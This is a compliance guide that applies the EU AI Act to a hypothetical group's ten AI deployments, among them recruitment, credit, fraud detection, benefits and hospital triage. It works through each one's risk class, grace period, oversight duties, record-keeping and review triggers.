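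| Deployment | Class | Date of the Act's duties | Main duties | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bought CV-ranking agent for shop jobs, in use since March 2026 and unchanged | High-risk (employment) | None while the design is unchanged | GDPR review if it rejects people by itself | Low, if the vendor can prove the date and version |
| 2. The same product for head-office jobs, with interview scoring since February 2028 | High-risk (employment) | February 2028 | Deployer duties, including overseers, logs and notices | Low |
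| 3. Consumer credit agent built in-house, first used in January 2028 | High-risk (credit) | January 2028 | Provider and deployer duties; impact assessment; GDPR and consumer credit rules | Low |
| 4. Detector of forged income statements, in use since 2025 | Probably not a listed use | None | GDPR review if a flag alone blocks a loan | Medium, because the credit agent uses its flags |
| 5. Bought customer service chatbot, in use since 2025 | Transparency | 2 August 2026 | Customers must know that it is a machine | Low |
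| 6. Coding agent for the group's programmers | Minimal risk | None | None specific to this class | Low, if the vendor excludes high-risk uses |
| 7. Office assistant that rates employees for appraisals, since January 2028 | Probably high-risk (employment) | January 2028 | Probably provider and deployer duties | High |
| 8. File sorter that has fed the benefits agent since June 2027 | High-risk as part of the benefits agent | 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant change | The same as for the benefits agent | Medium |
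| 9. Benefits agent built by the group and run for a municipality since May 2026 | High-risk (public benefits) | 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant change | Provider and deployer duties; impact assessment; GDPR already applies | Medium |
| 10. Emergency triage device that the hospital began using in January 2028, when its vendor first sold it in the EU | High-risk (probably regulated product) | Probably none while the design is unchanged | Deployer duties since January 2028 if the Annex III date applies | High |

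Seven of the ten deployments are high-risk or probably high-risk, but only three clearly or probably have oversight duties in March 2028. Risk classification alone is therefore a poor guide to how much work the group has to do.

### Two versions of one recruitment agent

The shops and head office use the same product, but the oversight duties apply to them differently. The shops' version has not changed, so the grace period covers it. Head office switched to a version that also scores interview answers. The European Commission's draft treats such scoring as high-risk, and the new score can affect who gets a job. The update is therefore probably a significant change, which would mean head office needed overseers from the first day it used the new version.

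The vendor would gain little by calling the interview scorer a separate product to keep the CV ranking exempt. A separate scorer that first went on sale in February 2028 has no grace period of its own, so only the CV ranking's status is in doubt. If the two scores together influence who gets the job, the draft's rule on combined systems would also make them a single system.

The shops' exemption depends on the vendor keeping the old version available. If every customer receives the new version with interview scoring turned off, the shops are no longer using exactly the design from 2026. The group should ask the vendor to confirm that the inactive feature does not affect CV scores, and should rerun the invented applications it used for testing before the cut-off date.

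The update also means repeating test 2. If the scorer infers nervousness or enthusiasm from an applicant's voice or face, the ban on emotion detection at work may apply. Analysing the wording of typed answers is less likely to breach the ban, because the Commission does not regard it as using biometric data.

### Credit and fraud detection

The credit agent's date is clear because the group built it and first used it in January 2028. If the group had bought it from a vendor that sold it to another EU lender in 2026, the agent could have been exempt.

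A November 2027 trial on past loan applications would probably not have counted as first use. The Commission says in its draft that banks do not put a credit system into service when they test changes to approved capital models in a non-live environment. The same reasoning should apply to other trials that affect no real applicant.

The fraud detector is harder to classify because two rules in the draft conflict. The exception for fraud detection keeps it outside the credit rules, even if a lender uses its output to assess creditworthiness. But the rule on combined systems could make it part of the group's credit agent, which uses the detector's flags.

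The rule on fraud should probably prevail, because it is more specific and Annex III itself contains the exception. That argument is strongest if a flag sends the application to an investigator. It is weaker if the credit agent lowers the applicant's score, because the detector then helps predict whether the applicant will repay. The group could remove much of the doubt by having an investigator resolve each flag before the credit agent scores the application.

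### The chatbot, coding agent and office assistant

The Commission published guidelines on the chatbot's transparency duties two weeks before those duties started to apply, Piñeiro (2026) reports in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*. The duty to make clear that a chatbot is a machine falls mainly on its provider, so the group should check that the vendor has done so and that the group's own settings don't hide the notice.

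The chatbot may also help customers apply for loans. The Commission's draft allows such a tool to explain the application form and show how an answer might affect the chance of approval, as long as it takes no part in the credit assessment. If the group starts sending chat transcripts to the credit agent, the chatbot has to go through test 4 again.

The coding agent is low-risk in this use, but its work can affect other rows of the table. If it rewrites the credit agent's scoring rules, the team should record that change in the credit agent's version history. If managers use its logs to compare programmers' productivity, that use is a separate deployment for monitoring employees and is probably high-risk.

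The office assistant's status is the least certain of the three. Its vendor clearly prohibits using it to evaluate staff, but in January 2028 the human resources department saved a prompt that rates employees and connected it to their performance records. The group has probably become the provider of a high-risk system. If so, it needs technical documentation, a conformity assessment and overseers.

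The simplest solution is to delete the workflow. Managers could still use the assistant to improve the wording of finished appraisals. The Commission would exempt this use if the tool does not change the ratings. It needs its own row, even though managers use the same program.

If human resources had set up the workflow in spring 2027, the grace period might have covered it until a significant change, such as a new underlying model.

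### Benefits work for a municipality

The file sorter could fall into any of three classes, depending on how its output is used. If it only decides which office should handle an application, it falls outside the list under the Commission's draft. If it files documents in fixed folders for a case handler to read, the filter probably applies, provided the sorter does not assess them. In this portfolio, its output goes to the benefits agent, which recommends whether to grant the benefit. A misfiled payslip could change that recommendation, so the sorter is probably part of the high-risk system.

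The date of the link also matters. The group connected the sorter in June 2027, before the cut-off. If it had done so in early 2028, the link might have been a significant change to the benefits agent and brought the 2030 deadline forward to the day the sorter was connected.

The benefits agent is high-risk because Annex III covers systems that companies use on behalf of public authorities. The Commission's draft includes companies to which an authority has delegated part of its work. However, the 2030 deadline in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 applies to systems "intended to be used by public authorities", with no mention of companies acting on their behalf.

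The group should plan for August 2030. It could argue that the deadline does not cover its agent, which would then be exempt until its design changes significantly, and the difference in wording gives that argument some support. But accepting this argument would let a municipality avoid the deadline by hiring a contractor, and the Commission explains in its draft that the words "on behalf of" in Annex III are meant to prevent this kind of avoidance.

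The group should also agree with the municipality on who the deployer is. If the municipality decides how to use the agent and the group only runs it, the municipality may have to appoint the overseers. The contract should name the overseers, because otherwise each side may assume that the other has appointed them.

### The triage device

The hospital's device decides which emergency patients a doctor should see first. The usual conditions of the product route apply to it, according to MDCG (2025), the EU's coordination group for medical devices. It needs an outside assessment if it is in class IIa, IIb or III, but generally not if it is a self-certified class I device, according to MedDeviceGuide's trade article *EU AI Act high risk classification guidelines medical device guide*.

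Suppose the hospital's device is in class IIa. The cut-off for regulated products is 2 August 2028, so a device that first went on sale in January 2028 would be exempt while its design stays the same. But Annex III also lists emergency patient triage, and its cut-off was 2 December 2027. If that date applies, the hospital has had the full deployer duties since January.

The Commission's draft supports the later date, because it applies Annex III to triage systems that do not meet the conditions of the product route. However, under the same draft, qualifying medical devices "shall also be classified" under the product route, which could mean that both routes apply. Under the amended Article 43(3), a system can fall under both, but the article only determines which conformity assessment the provider must follow.

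The hospital should appoint overseers without waiting for an answer, because the effort is small compared with the harm to a patient who waits too long. If the device were in class I, it would normally fall under Annex III, and the duties would have applied from first use.

### Checking present oversight against the duties

For each high-risk row, the team compares what overseers can do now with what the Act requires. The table separates the legal requirements from measures that go further.

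| Question | Required by the Act | Good practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees the agent? | Competent and trained people with authority and support | A named deputy and a maximum workload for each shift |
| Can they intervene? | The provider must enable them to override outputs and stop the system | A timed practice stop every three months |
| Would they notice a problem? | The deployer must monitor the system according to the instructions | Planted errors and a minimum detection rate |
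| Can someone reconstruct a case? | The deployer must keep logs under its control for at least six months | Logs that also show the overseer's decision and reason |
| Do people know about the system? | The employer must inform workers; the deployer must inform people affected by Annex III decisions | A simple way to ask for a second look |
| What happens after a fault? | The deployer must suspend a system that may present a risk, and report this | A day each year on which staff handle cases without the agent |

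Suppose the check of head office's recruitment agent finds that two recruiters can override its scores, but their training covered only CVs. It also finds that the group deletes the logs after 90 days, that only the vendor can stop the agent, and that a practice stop took four hours.

The group can correct the training and the log settings itself. The vendor is mainly responsible for the slow stop, but at 50 rejections an hour, the agent could reject 200 people before it halts. Until the vendor provides a faster control, the group should either let recruiters cut off the agent's access to email and the applicant database or stop using the agent.

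Checking for discrimination may require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin. Since July 2026, Article 4a has allowed deployers to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Among other conditions, the deployer must show that anonymised or invented data would not be enough, and must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. The article does not require deployers to carry out these checks.

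The team can use the same table for exempt systems. For those systems, a missing overseer is a risk rather than a breach of Article 26, so the report to management should list risks and breaches separately.

### Records that support the grace period

The Act does not prescribe a file for exempt systems, but an organisation that relies on the grace period should expect an authority to ask for evidence. The file should contain:

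- **Proof of the first date:** for a bought agent, a dated contract or access record from the vendor's first EU customer; for an in-house agent, the release record and the first real case.
- **Proof of the class:** instructions and sales material from before the cut-off, showing that the system was already high-risk.
- **The old design:** a dated description of the version in use just before the cut-off, with test cases and their results.
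- **Later changes:** a list of every update, the reason for treating it as minor, and a comparison with the old version's test results.

The organisation should keep its own copies for as long as it uses the system, because a vendor may delete old files or go out of business.

Under the Commission's draft, the definition of a "material change" in EU rules on banks' internal capital models will also be relevant to deciding whether an older credit system has changed significantly. A bank that has already classified a change under those rules should add that decision to the file.

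### Events that reopen a row

An annual review would miss many changes to agents. The organisation should therefore review a deployment whenever one of these events occurs, starting from the relevant test:

- Someone gives the agent a new purpose or uses it on a new group of people (test 2).
- The vendor changes its terms, instructions or sales material (test 3).
- Someone connects the agent to another system (test 4).
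- The organisation puts its own name on the agent (test 6).
- The model, instructions, criteria, tools or approval steps change (test 2, because a new feature may involve a banned practice).
- A public authority becomes a customer (test 9).

An agent's oversight needs to be checked again after a serious error or when a trained overseer leaves, even if the agent's classification stays the same. The team can build some of these triggers into existing procedures. For example, the IT department could notify the team before granting an agent new permissions.

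New guidance can also change the result. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advises companies to consider reviewing how they classify their AI uses in light of the Commission's draft guidelines. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (Secure Privacy, 2026), a vendor's article, highlights systems that a team has recorded as out of scope because they only rank, filter or prepare information for a person. An auditor should reopen those rows first when the final guidelines appear. The later guidelines on substantial modification will mainly affect test 8.

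### Whether to meet the duties early

The main reason to appoint overseers for an exempt agent is that its exemption may end suddenly, since the Act gives no extra time after a significant change. An agent with a 30% chance of such a change each year has about a one-in-three chance of still being exempt after three years. Training recruiters and preparing a manual process could take longer than installing an update that ends the exemption.

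Older systems can also have serious faults that nobody has looked for. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that the Dutch probation service stopped using its risk assessment systems after government inspectors found errors, the most serious being that one system underestimated the risk of reoffending. Researchers had warned the justice ministry in 2020 about the use of postcodes in one of the algorithms. If an older system like this counts as high-risk AI, its users would have until August 2030 to meet the Act's requirements.

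Organisations also have good reasons to delay some of the work. The European standard on human oversight is still a draft, so a vendor that redesigns its product now may have to redesign it again. An organisation that plans to retire an agent within a few months may reasonably do only what other laws require.

Most organisations should start with the deployer's duties, which depend less on unfinished standards. For the shops' CV-ranking agent, the group could name two recruiters, give them time to review a sample of rejections, test the stop control and keep the logs for six months. It could leave the conformity assessment to the vendor until a significant change makes one necessary. If the recruiters miss most of the planted errors, the group should fix that before extending the arrangement to other agents.
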